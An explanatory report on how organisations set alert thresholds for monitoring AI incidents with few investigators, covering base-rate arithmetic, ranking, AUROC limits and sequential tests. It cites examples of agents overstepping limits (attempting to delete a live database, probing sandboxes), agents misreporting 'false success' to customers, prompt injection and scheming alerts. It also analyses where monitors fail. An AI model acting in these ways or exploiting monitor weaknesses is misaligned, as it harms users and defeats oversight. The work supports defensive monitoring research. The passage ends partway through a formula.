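# Setting Alert Thresholds for AI Incident Monitoring When Investigators Are Scarce

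## Incidents, alerts and the arithmetic of rare events

AI incident monitoring means watching AI systems in everyday use for events that have harmed people or suggest that harm is coming. The companies that build the systems do most of it, by running automated checks over records of what their models did. Government agencies and independent databases also do some, mostly by collecting reports. All of them are short of investigators. Software can read millions of records a week, but a person may need hours to find out what happened in one of them. Monitors therefore have to set a threshold and generally investigate only the cases above it.

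The shortage of investigators is severe. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles the published figures for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves by running code and using other software, now do much of the work inside the company. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered and summarised the flags.

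### What counts as an incident

A company asks an agent to tidy up a test folder, and the agent instead tries to delete the company's live customer database. If the deletion succeeds, it is an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If it fails because the agent lacks permission, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Either way, it is also a precursor, meaning any event, harmful or not, that raises the probability of a serious incident or reveals that the probability is already raised. The agent may well do the same thing again, perhaps where nothing would prevent it.

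Some precursors are not even near misses. An agent that tests the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) and then gives up has endangered nobody, but its developer has still learned something about what might happen in a weaker sandbox.

An alert is a session, a count or a cluster of reports that a monitoring rule marks for human investigation. The threshold is the lowest score or statistic that triggers an alert. The investigative budget is the number of alerts an organisation can investigate in a given period, or the hours of expert work it can devote to them. Based on the figures above, Anthropic's budget is about 50 transcripts a week.

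These are working definitions, and official bodies use the word "incident" differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights and damage to property. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard".

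The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit a case, uses a different definition from the OECD's. Its editors' guide covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", a definition that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) presents alongside the OECD's. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and it found no consensus definition as of July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still found that some definitions included unrealised harm and others excluded it.

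The blocked deletion is a hazard under the OECD's definition, an incident under the database's, and a near miss in the terms used here. Two organisations could therefore agree on every fact about a system and still publish very different incident rates for it. Most legal definitions are narrower still. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition in US state laws.

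### Sessions, counts and clusters of reports

The smallest unit a threshold can apply to is a session, one continuous run of work by a model. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the session's record and scores it. Only the developer or the business deploying the model can do this, because nobody else holds the records. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the company applies to its internal traffic. The lowest layer is activation probes, which read a model's internal computations rather than its words. Above them are a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response, and each step up needs its own threshold.

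Developers also review old sessions. In one such sweep, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for a closer look, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company did not find one January incident until August. Scoring sessions also misses some incidents, whatever the threshold. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

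A threshold can also apply to a count over time, such as the number of blocked deletions this week compared with an ordinary week. Developers keep these counts, and a regulator can monitor them too if the developer shares them. Anthropic publishes its count of banned accounts. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 for January to June 2025, and the next edition, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), gives 1.45 million for July to December. The count more than doubled, but the totals alone do not establish whether misuse did too, because Anthropic may also have gained users or become better at catching the offenders it already had.

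Some harm shows up only in counts. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents. They found that current rules, which mostly look at one event at a time, are badly suited to harm that accumulates. In one case, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, were making about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. A reviewer scoring any one image might rate it as a moderate harm, but regulators reacted to the volume. For harms that are always present at some level, Gomez and colleagues want the trigger to be an abnormal change in rate, severity or distribution, because a rule triggered by the harm's presence would fire constantly.

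Public databases and most regulators work from reports by companies, users, researchers and journalists, without access to the sessions or the totals. Their threshold is the number of similar reports, about the same product or the same kind of failure, that is enough to open a case. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of October 2025, with 5,300 reports about them. The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles about the same event, which language models sort into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. Developers who are legally required to report do so to public authorities such as the EU's AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services.

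Reports are the hardest of these materials to interpret. Abraham and colleagues point out that a rising number of reports can mean that the harm has become more common per use, that more people are using the system, or that a larger share of cases is coming to light. The arithmetic is easiest to follow when a developer scores its own sessions, because it knows how many sessions there were.

### One laboratory, one week

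A hypothetical laboratory's agents run 1,000,000 sessions a week, of which ten are true precursors. The base rate, meaning the share of all monitored events that are true precursors or incidents, is 1 in 100,000. The laboratory's staff can investigate 200 sessions a week.

The laboratory has a monitor that looks excellent on paper. Its sensitivity, the share of true precursors that raise an alert, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert, is 0.1%. (Names vary. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, uses "miss rate" for what is left of 100% after subtracting the sensitivity, and "false alarm rate" for the false-positive rate.)

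That week, 9 of the 10 precursors raise an alert, and so do about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions (0.1%). The investigators face about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is 9 divided by 1,009, or about 0.9%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99 in every hundred alerts here are false. The rate is the share of harmless sessions that trigger an alert, and there are a million harmless sessions. It is easy to misread the rate as "one alert in a thousand is false", a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for AI monitors, builds its scoring around the fact that when malicious events are rare enough, even a detector with high nominal performance produces mostly false alarms.

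In general, with base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f:

precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Doing the same calculation in odds shows how much an alert changes the probability that a session is a precursor. Before any alert, the odds are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, s/f, which here is 0.9/0.001, or 900. That is strong evidence by almost any standard, but it raises the odds to only about 1 to 111. For an alert to be as likely true as false at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alerts a week instead of a thousand.

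Now leave the monitor alone and change only the number of precursors.

| True precursors a week | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 10 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 700 | 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |

With a single precursor a week, precision drops tenfold, to about one true alert in 1,100. As long as nearly all alerts are false, precision is roughly proportional to the base rate, so whether a monitor is precise enough to be useful depends on what it is looking for. The bottom row is plausible too. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, a figure that Gomez and colleagues cite. That figure counts users rather than sessions, but if 0.07% of the laboratory's sessions were of the kind it was looking for, there would be 700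 a week. About two in five alerts would then be true, from the same monitor whose alerts were nearly all false when it was looking for rare sabotage.

This matters when reading published results, because benchmarks probably contain far more misbehaviour than most real traffic. *StepShield* (2026) tests monitors on recorded agent sessions, 8.1% of them rogue. Its best monitor, a language model acting as judge, has a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of about 60%. The paper presents this as the result at "realistic base rates". A base rate of 8.1% may be realistic for some uses, but for the laboratory here it would mean 81,000 rogue sessions a week. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same judge would raise about 56,000 false alerts a week and nine or ten true ones.

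*PreAct-Bench* chooses its base rate more carefully. It uses 8%, the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only the closest available proxy for how often models themselves misbehave. It defines an informative monitor as one that misses at most 25% of cases and reaches at least 70% precision at that base rate. A monitor that barely meets both criteria has a false-positive rate of about 2.8%, which would produce about 28,000 false alerts a week in the running example. The benchmarks are still useful because sensitivity and false-positive rates can carry over to a new setting if the sessions are similar enough, although precision carries over only if the base rate does too.

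The monitor in the example is very good compared with these, and its flag rate is roughly in line with practice. It flags about one session in a thousand, and Anthropic's monitors flag one to two per thousand. But the example assumes more staff than is realistic. Its 200 investigations cover about a fifth of the alerts, whereas Anthropic investigates one in 2,000.

### The number nobody has

The example so far assumes ten precursors a week. A real laboratory does not know how many it has, and it cannot reliably work this out from the weekly number of alerts. Ten precursors produce about 1,009 alerts in an average week and one produces about 1,001, but chance alone moves the number of false alerts up or down by about 30 from one week to the next.

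Investigating alerts helps staff estimate how many precursors there are, but slowly. Suppose they pick 200 of the alerts at random and judge every one correctly. If the week's traffic contains ten precursors, they will find about two on average, with a 14% chance of finding none. If it contains one, the chance of finding none is 82%. A week with no finds is therefore some evidence for the lower figure, but not enough to rely on. The alerts also exclude any precursors that the monitor missed, so the 90% sensitivity figure has to come from another source, usually tests on staged or already known cases. A new kind of trouble may not resemble any of those cases.

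Lowering the threshold flags more precursors, but also many more harmless sessions, each of which can take up an investigation that a real precursor needed. Raising it reduces the number of alerts but leaves more precursors unread. A laboratory could calculate the best threshold if it knew its base rate and how much weight to give each kind of mistake. With 200 investigations a week, and no way of knowing whether the traffic contains one precursor, ten or a hundred, the laboratory has to decide which errors to accept.

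## Choosing a threshold when only some alerts can be investigated

There are two standard rules for deciding which alerts to investigate. Under the cost rule, staff compare the cost of an investigation with the loss it is likely to avert. Under the capacity rule, they choose the threshold that lets them find the most precursors with the number of investigations they can do. The two rules give the same threshold once the cost of an investigation includes the value of the other work the investigator could have done.

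### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a session is a true precursor, L the loss that an investigation would avert if it is one, and c the cost of investigating. The cost rule is to investigate whenever

p × L > c

or, equivalently, whenever p is above c/L. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an investigation takes $500 of staff time and that catching a precursor averts $500,000 of damage on average. The threshold is then a probability of 0.1%, and the laboratory should be willing to read up to 999 harmless sessions for every precursor it catches. By this standard the monitor described above, with a precision of 0.9%, is a bargain. Each of its alerts is worth about $4,500 on average and costs $500 to check.

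L is the loss that the investigation prevents, which can be much smaller than the loss that the precursor could lead to. If a customer would have reported the same problem an hour later, the investigation prevents only an hour of damage. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts for palliative care, similarly counts only the benefit that a prediction model adds to what doctors would have done anyway.

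Monitors usually produce scores rather than probabilities, so the laboratory has to convert one into the other. What matters is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a given score is among precursors than among harmless sessions. With a base rate of b, the cost rule becomes: investigate when the likelihood ratio is above

c / (L − c) × (1 − b) / b

The required ratio is about 100 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 1,000 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000,000. The laboratory therefore needs the base rate to turn the cost rule into a score threshold, but it doesn't know the base rate. The rule also doesn't account for staffing, so if 5,000 sessions a week pass the test, it requires investigating all of them.

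### The capacity rule

The capacity rule chooses the threshold with the highest sensitivity that keeps the number of alerts within a cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson form, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who proved in 1933 that the most sensitive test at a fixed false-positive rate flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes both the capped form and a cost form for monitors of AI agents, and uses the capped form because its experiments did not measure the cost of a false alarm.

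The laboratory can investigate only 200 alerts per 1,000,000 sessions, so it needs a false-positive rate of about 0.02% or lower. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.019% and a sensitivity of 60%. It would raise about 190 false alerts and 6 true ones, and the staff could investigate all 196.

The laboratory can find this threshold without knowing its base rate by sorting an ordinary week's scores and taking roughly the 200th highest. Precursors are so rare that they hardly affect the result. The stricter threshold raises about 191 alerts if the traffic contains one precursor and 196 if it contains ten. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, make the same point about their tests, where they set thresholds from harmless traffic alone. They add that in practice review capacity, rather than a precision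 target, determines the operating point.

Hospitals face a similar choice. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for AI monitoring in intensive care, would have the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed unit scores each patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If the staff will tolerate two alerts a day, the alert rate can't exceed 1.7%, however well the model performs on other measures.

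Setting a very low rate does take a lot of harmless data. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below α, the laboratory needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

independent harmless cases, by a formula that Gao uses. For a rate of 5% that is 59 cases, but for 0.02% it is about 15,000. A laboratory with a million sessions a week has plenty. Researchers often don't: one of Gao's four test settings had only 23 harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify a threshold even at 10%.

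Without the base rate, the laboratory can't work out whether the monitoring is worth paying for. Investigating 196 alerts costs $98,000 a week in the example. If there are ten precursors a week, the programme finds six and averts $3 million of damage. If there is one every three weeks, it roughly breaks even, and if there is one a year, it loses money almost every week. The threshold, the staff and the weekly workload would look nearly the same in all three cases.

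### The price of an investigation

The link between the two rules comes from constrained optimisation. Let xᵢ be 1 if the laboratory investigates session i and 0 if it doesn't. The laboratory wants to choose the xᵢ so as to maximise

Σ xᵢ (pᵢ L − c), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ B

where B is the investigative budget. The standard method (a Lagrange multiplier) replaces the cap with an extra charge λ on every investigation, just high enough that only B sessions are still worth investigating. The rule for a single session is then

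pᵢ L > c + λ

This is the cost rule with λ added to the cost. λ is the net gain the laboratory would get from reading the best session it has to leave unread. If the laboratory has spare capacity, λ is zero and the ordinary cost rule applies.

The running example allows a rough estimate of λ. The looser threshold raises about 813 more alerts than the stricter one, and three of them are true. An extra alert therefore has, on average, a 0.37% chance of being a precursor. Investigating it would avert about $1,850 of expected damage and cost $500, for a net gain of about $1,350. Investigating all the extra alerts would avert more damage than it cost, but nobody has time to do it. The best of these alerts must be worth at least the average, so λ is at least $1,350. This raises the probability needed to justify an investigation from 0.1% to at least 0.37%.

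λ is also useful to whoever sets the budget, because hiring another investigator averts more damage than it costs as long as λ is well above zero. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) covers a more general system, in which software clears the cases below one threshold, acts on those above another, and sends the rest to people. It finds the best pair of thresholds at each budget, which shows how much an additional unit of human review is worth. If all errors count equally and the scores are accurate probabilities, people should get the cases closest to 50%. When precursors are rare, almost every session scores far below 50%, so the closest cases are usually the highest-scoring ones.

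### False alerts push out true ones

Suppose the laboratory keeps the looser threshold and its staff investigate 200 of the 1,009 alerts, chosen at random. On average, they will find about 1.8 of the nine true alerts (9 × 200/1,009). That is about four fewer than at the stricter threshold, even though the monitor flags three more precursors, because the extra false alerts take up investigations that would have gone to true ones.

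A still looser threshold makes this worse. The table adds one with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 99%.

| False-positive rate | Order of work | Alerts | True alerts | Precursors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.019% | any | 196 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1% | random | 1,009 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 1% | random | about 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | highest score first | 1,009 | 9 | about 6 |
| 1% | highest score first | about 10,000 | 9.9 | about 6 |

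The loss disappears in the last two rows. If investigators start with the highest score and work down, their first 196 cases are the same sessions that the strict threshold would have flagged. The laboratory can then set the official threshold anywhere at or below the score of the 200th session and get the same result, because nobody investigates the sessions ranked below it. The laboratory needs a better scoring method to find more than about six precursors with 200 investigations.

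Better ranking can greatly increase the number of problems investigators find on a fixed budget. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested several ways of choosing 20% of a language model's answers to questions about company filings for human review. Random choice catches 20% of the errors. Ranking the answers by the model's own judgement of whether they were true caught 37%, and ranking them with a probe on the model's internal activations caught 45%. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have caught only two-thirds of the errors.

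The cut-off still matters in some situations. If an alert automatically stops an agent, every session that scores above the cut-off is stopped, whether or not a person looks at it. And a laboratory that wants to respond the same day can't wait until the end of the week to rank that week's alerts. It has to set the cut-off in advance, from earlier traffic, and accept that the number of alerts will vary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compared statistical methods for raising alarms while a model is still producing its output, and found that one calibrated threshold was simple and effective. The main limitation it reported was that a monitor's performance depends on the quality of the underlying signal.

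### Tied scores

Investigating alerts in score order helps only if the scores differ. Many monitors are language models that give a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, or only a yes or no. If the looser monitor in the running example gave only a yes or no, all 1,009 alerts would be tied, and the laboratory would again find 1.8 precursors.

If a fraction φ of harmless cases gets the maximum score, any threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum the "saturation floor". Their benchmark has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work, including cases of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads. They wanted to know how much each monitor could catch with a false-positive rate below 10%. The lowest rate that any threshold could reach was 63% for one monitor that read the whole conversation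 and 86% for another, so neither could be used within the 10% limit.

The cause was probably that these monitors judged the content of the conversation. The harmless transcripts in this part of the benchmark all contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had declined to follow. When Pramod and colleagues told the first monitor to rate the agent's current action instead, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the 10% budget. That is a large improvement from a change of prompt, though a single model wrote all the agents' behaviour in the benchmark.

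A budget of 0.02% is much harder to meet. Most of the monitors in that study averaged five ratings from 1 to 10, which allows only 46 different scores. If one harmless session in a thousand gets five tens, a thousand sessions a week tie for the highest score, and the staff can read only a fifth of them.

One way to break ties between sessions with the same rating is to use the probabilities the model assigns to each possible rating. Suppose a model puts 55% of its probability on a 9 and 45% on a 10 for one session, and 95% on a 9 and 5% on a 10 for another. If the monitor reports only the most likely rating, both sessions get a 9, but their probability-weighted averages are 9.45 and 9.05. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that single ratings can lose distinctions that probability-weighted ratings keep.

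These probabilities may bunch together too. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) measured the probability that language models gave to "yes" when they checked answers to mathematics problems. Between 68% and 96% of the values were near 0 or 1, but exact ties were much less common. The six combinations of model and problem set each had between 137 and 1,686 distinct values. The method also works for people outside the company that runs the model. Commercial services typically reveal the probabilities of only the 20 most likely next words or word fragments, but this restriction made almost no difference to the results. The laboratory would have to check against known cases whether a session scoring 0.9998 is more suspicious than one scoring 0.9997, because the count of distinct values can't establish this.

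### Why a good average ranking can fail

Researchers usually summarise a monitor's ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still be useless to the laboratory, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking and the investigators can read only the top of it. Suppose all ten precursors score higher than 99% of the harmless sessions and lower than the remaining 1%. The AUROC is then 0.99, but about 10,000 harmless sessions rank above every precursor, so investigators who read the top 200 sessions find no precursors.

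Gao found a milder version of the same problem in real monitors. Gao tested activation probes in four settings, fixing each threshold on separate data beforehand. On a set of high-stakes user requests, a probe combined with a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of the true cases when the threshold was set for at most 5% false alarms. In a test of whether a model was about to refuse a request, the corresponding figures were 0.935 and 72%. The worst result came from agents facing prompt injection, where one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but, at its 5% threshold, detected none of the 38 cases in which the attack succeeded at least once.

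Some of this reflects caution rather than poor ranking. With little calibration data, the method picks a strict threshold to be safe, and in the first of these tests the actual false-alarm rate was only 0.7%. The sample of 38 cases was also small, two short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. For prompt injection, however, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20%, because the test cases differed from those used for calibration. A laboratory with the same mismatch would get about twice as many false alarms as it had planned for.

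Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can also be a mistake. In an exploratory test, Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold it detected 81% of true cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms.

Even a 5% budget would be enormous in the running example, at 50,000 alerts a week. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports a result closer to the relevant range. It used a probe to predict when an agent that someone had tried to recruit would leak information. At a strict threshold, the probe flagged 0.1% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused, and caught 21% of the leaking calls. The running example assumes 90% sensitivity at 0.1% and 60% at 0.02%, so its monitor may be much better than those the laboratory could get.

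That study also set its strict threshold per episode rather than per call, because flags cluster and the number of episodes that will contain a flag can't be calculated from the rate per call alone. Gao calculates that if each step of a task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. A laboratory that investigates whole sessions therefore has to measure false alarms per session.

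Sometimes a simple score is better than a sophisticated one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", where an agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it hasn't issued one. Advani tested a small word-frequency classifier and five language-model judges on simulated customer-service conversations. When each method flagged the top 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%.

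That comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test conversations, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. When 45% of conversations are false successes, flagging 10% of conversations can find at most 22% of them, however good the method. The same figures can be used to calculate false-positive rates, which don't depend on the mix of cases. The classifier still did better, finding 72% of false successes at a false-positive rate of about 5%, while the judge found 13% at about 8%.

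It may also be smaller in practice. The classifier's published results imply an AUROC of about 0.9. The AUROC was 0.94 when training and test conversations could involve the same tasks but 0.83 when they couldn't, so the 72% probably reflects the easier test. When Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was below 0.7. The judges tended to rate a conversation as successful if the agent's last message sounded confident, which is also what makes these failures hard to notice. It is therefore safer to test the score on the laboratory's own cases, at the alert rate its investigators can handle, before relying on it to order the queue.

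### When losses and workloads differ

So far every precursor has been worth the same and every investigation has taken the same time. If they vary, the natural order is by expected loss averted per hour of work:

p × L / h

where h is the number of hours the investigation will take. An alert with a 5% chance of being a $20,000 data leak, and an hour's work to check, is worth $1,000 an hour. An alert with a 0.1% chance of revealing sabotage that would cost $50 million, and ten hours' work to check, is worth $5,000 an hour. The second alert should go first, although it is fifty times less likely to be true.

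Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for checking AI-written answers in *Risk Is Not Review Value*. They multiply the estimated risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divide by the cost of review. Ranking cases by such a score and working down the list only approximates the best choice, because investigations can't be split to fit the hours left. Finding the best set of cases for a fixed number of hours is a knapsack problem. The approximation is good as long as no single case takes up much of the available time.

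The experiment had 720 answers, half of them wrong, and enough capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But the available evidence was enough to fix about 43 of the answers chosen by risk, compared with 102 of those chosen by review value. After the fixes, 88% of the wrong answers were still in circulation when reviews were chosen by risk, compared with 72% when they were chosen by review value.

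Taking fixability into account worsened a measure that weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, because some of the most serious errors were the hardest to fix. This could be a serious problem in incident monitoring. An agent that misleads its overseers in a way nobody knows how to correct would get a low fixability score, even though its developer would badly want to know about it. L should therefore include the value of finding out, such as the chance to delay a release or restrict what the agent can access. Park and colleagues assigned the severity and fixability values themselves, by type of error, but a real laboratory would have to estimate them.

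The hardest cases combine a huge loss with a tiny probability. Suppose the sabotage alert has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true rather than 1 in 1,000. Its value drops from $5,000 an hour to $50, and it falls from the top of the list to near the bottom. Experience is unlikely to settle which probability is right. Even if the higher one is correct, the laboratory could investigate 1,000 such alerts and still have a 37% chance of finding no sabotage.

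OpenAI's experience suggests that there may be little data for setting a threshold. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. That is somewhat reassuring, but it means the company has no real cases for estimating how often a top-level alert would be correct.

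Making L larger doesn't solve the problem either. If the possible loss is $50 billion, even the 1 in 100,000 alert is worth $50,000 an hour, and any session that could conceivably belong to the category outranks all the ordinary work. A reasonable compromise is to divide the budget. The laboratory might keep 40 of its 200 investigations for potentially catastrophic cases, rank those by probability alone, and rank everything else by expected loss per hour. Somebody still has to choose the number 40 without a formula, but the choice is explicit and doesn't depend on multiplying two unknown numbers.

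### Should the threshold be as low as possible?

Each step in a common argument for very sensitive monitoring is plausible but holds only under certain conditions. The argument is that a false alarm wastes a few hours and a missed precursor could lead to a catastrophe, so the threshold should be as low as possible.

A threshold can allow many more false alarms when software reviews the alerts. In the sweep of old transcripts described earlier, Anthropic used a first stage that looked for crude signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this stage flagged and re-identified the four incidents the company already knew about. No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so such a loose first stage was feasible only because the second stage was automated.

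For human investigators, a false alarm costs c + λ, where c is the cost of staff time and λ is the value of the work it displaces. In the running example, if investigators move from the stricter threshold to the looser one without sorting the alerts, they miss about four more precursors a week, which at $500,000 each costs around $2 million a week.

*StepShield* includes an extreme example, a pattern-matching monitor that caught 86% of rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. On the laboratory's traffic, it would raise about 780,000 alerts a week. Investigators who chose 200 of these at random each week would find a precursor about once every nine years. Choosing 200 sessions at random from all the traffic would take less than ten years to find one. Despite the monitor's 86% sensitivity, its alerts contain almost no information.

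Missed precursors are sometimes catastrophic, and this matters even though most are not. But the argument for lowering the alert threshold also assumes that an alert would have prevented the catastrophe. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits over the killings at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team rejected recommendations to alert the police about the alleged shooter. OpenAI denies the claims. If the allegation is true, people at the company already knew enough to be worried, so the company needed a lower threshold for calling the police, and a lower threshold for alerts would not have helped.

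The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. With unlimited staff, the cost rule gives a threshold of c/L, which is very low but not zero when L is very large. With limited staff, lowering the threshold displaces true alerts if nobody sorts the queue; otherwise, it adds cases at the bottom that nobody reaches. A large L is a reason to hire more investigators and build a better score.

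Another way to set a threshold is to cap misses instead of alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of software that decides which agent actions need human approval, looks for the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that miss nothing. It used 125 actions that one author had labelled by hand, 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. Zero misses in 83 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, and choosing the threshold on the same examples weakens the evidence further. A target of zero misses also puts no limit on the number of alerts. That is reasonable for an action like deleting a database, where the software can ask for permission every time. For a million sessions a week, it may mean flagging nearly everything, so investigators would still have to choose which alerts to investigate.

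## Detecting a rise in the incident rate: sequential tests and change detection

Some problems show up in a count, such as the number of times a laboratory's agents overwrite a customer's file, rather than in any single session. The laboratory has to decide how far such a count can rise before somebody investigates.

Suppose the laboratory in the running example normally has two of these incidents a week, and its software finds all of them. (If staff had to find them by investigating sessions, the delay would also depend on how many sessions they could check.) If the incidents are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and about 5% of ordinary weeks have five or more incidents. An alert at five therefore seems reasonable.

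### Looking every week

The laboratory applies the rule every week, and each test adds to the chance of a false alarm. With a 5% test on independent data each week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the laboratory instead retests all the accumulated data each week, the chance grows more slowly because the tests share data. It still reaches about a third after 50 tests and approaches 100% if the testing never stops.

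Companies that use one language model to grade another's answers have the same problem. A common check for changes in the grader compares its recent grades with human ones after every new observation, at a 5% significance level. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), this check raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

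*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five drift detectors, which compare new data with a reference set. Singh ran each detector daily for 30 simulated days on census records drawn from the reference set, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on almost none with batches of 250 or more. Its usual threshold of 0.2 does not change with batch size, and small batches often exceed it by chance.

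The other four detectors did much better, mostly with less than one false alarm in 30 days. But some missed real changes, and one, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost nothing. Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the published tables give identical counts with and without it.

Raising the weekly threshold is the simplest remedy. Raising it from five incidents to seven would reduce false alerts to about one every 220 weeks. But if the true rate doubled to four a week, the laboratory would wait nine weeks on average for a week with seven incidents. A run of weeks with five or six incidents is strong evidence of a rise, but it would not trigger an alert. Sequential methods add up the evidence from week to week and trigger an alert when the total crosses a threshold. The choice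 of method depends on whether the laboratory wants to know if the rate is too high or if it has changed.

### Is the rate above an acceptable level?

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), from the 1940s, compares an acceptable rate with an unacceptable one. Each week, the laboratory calculates how much more probable that week's count is at the unacceptable rate, takes the logarithm, and adds it to a running total. With Poisson counts and rates of two and four a week, a week with x incidents adds

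x × ln 2 − 2

so three or more incidents raise the total, and two or fewer lower it. The test ends when the total reaches either of two limits, approximately

ln((1 − β)/α) at the top and ln(β/(1 − α)) at the bottom

where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm and β the permitted chance of missing an unacceptable rate. If α is 5% and β is 10%, the limits are 2.9 and −2.3, and the test takes about three weeks on average at either rate. No other test with the same error rates is faster on average, provided that the data are independent and the two rates are the right ones to compare.

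Suppose the weekly counts are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5. The total falls to −1.9 in week 2, then climbs to 4.0 in week 7, crossing the upper limit. If week 2 had passed without an incident, the total would have been −2.6, and the test would have ended with the incident rate judged acceptable, just before the rate rose.

Vaccine regulators wanted a test that they could repeat often. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, at first used the SPRT for weekly testing, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*. It later developed the maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which does not require anyone to specify the unacceptable rate. The test uses whichever rate above the baseline fits the data best. With O incidents so far and E expected, the Poisson version is

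O × ln(O/E) − (O − E) if O is greater than E, and zero otherwise

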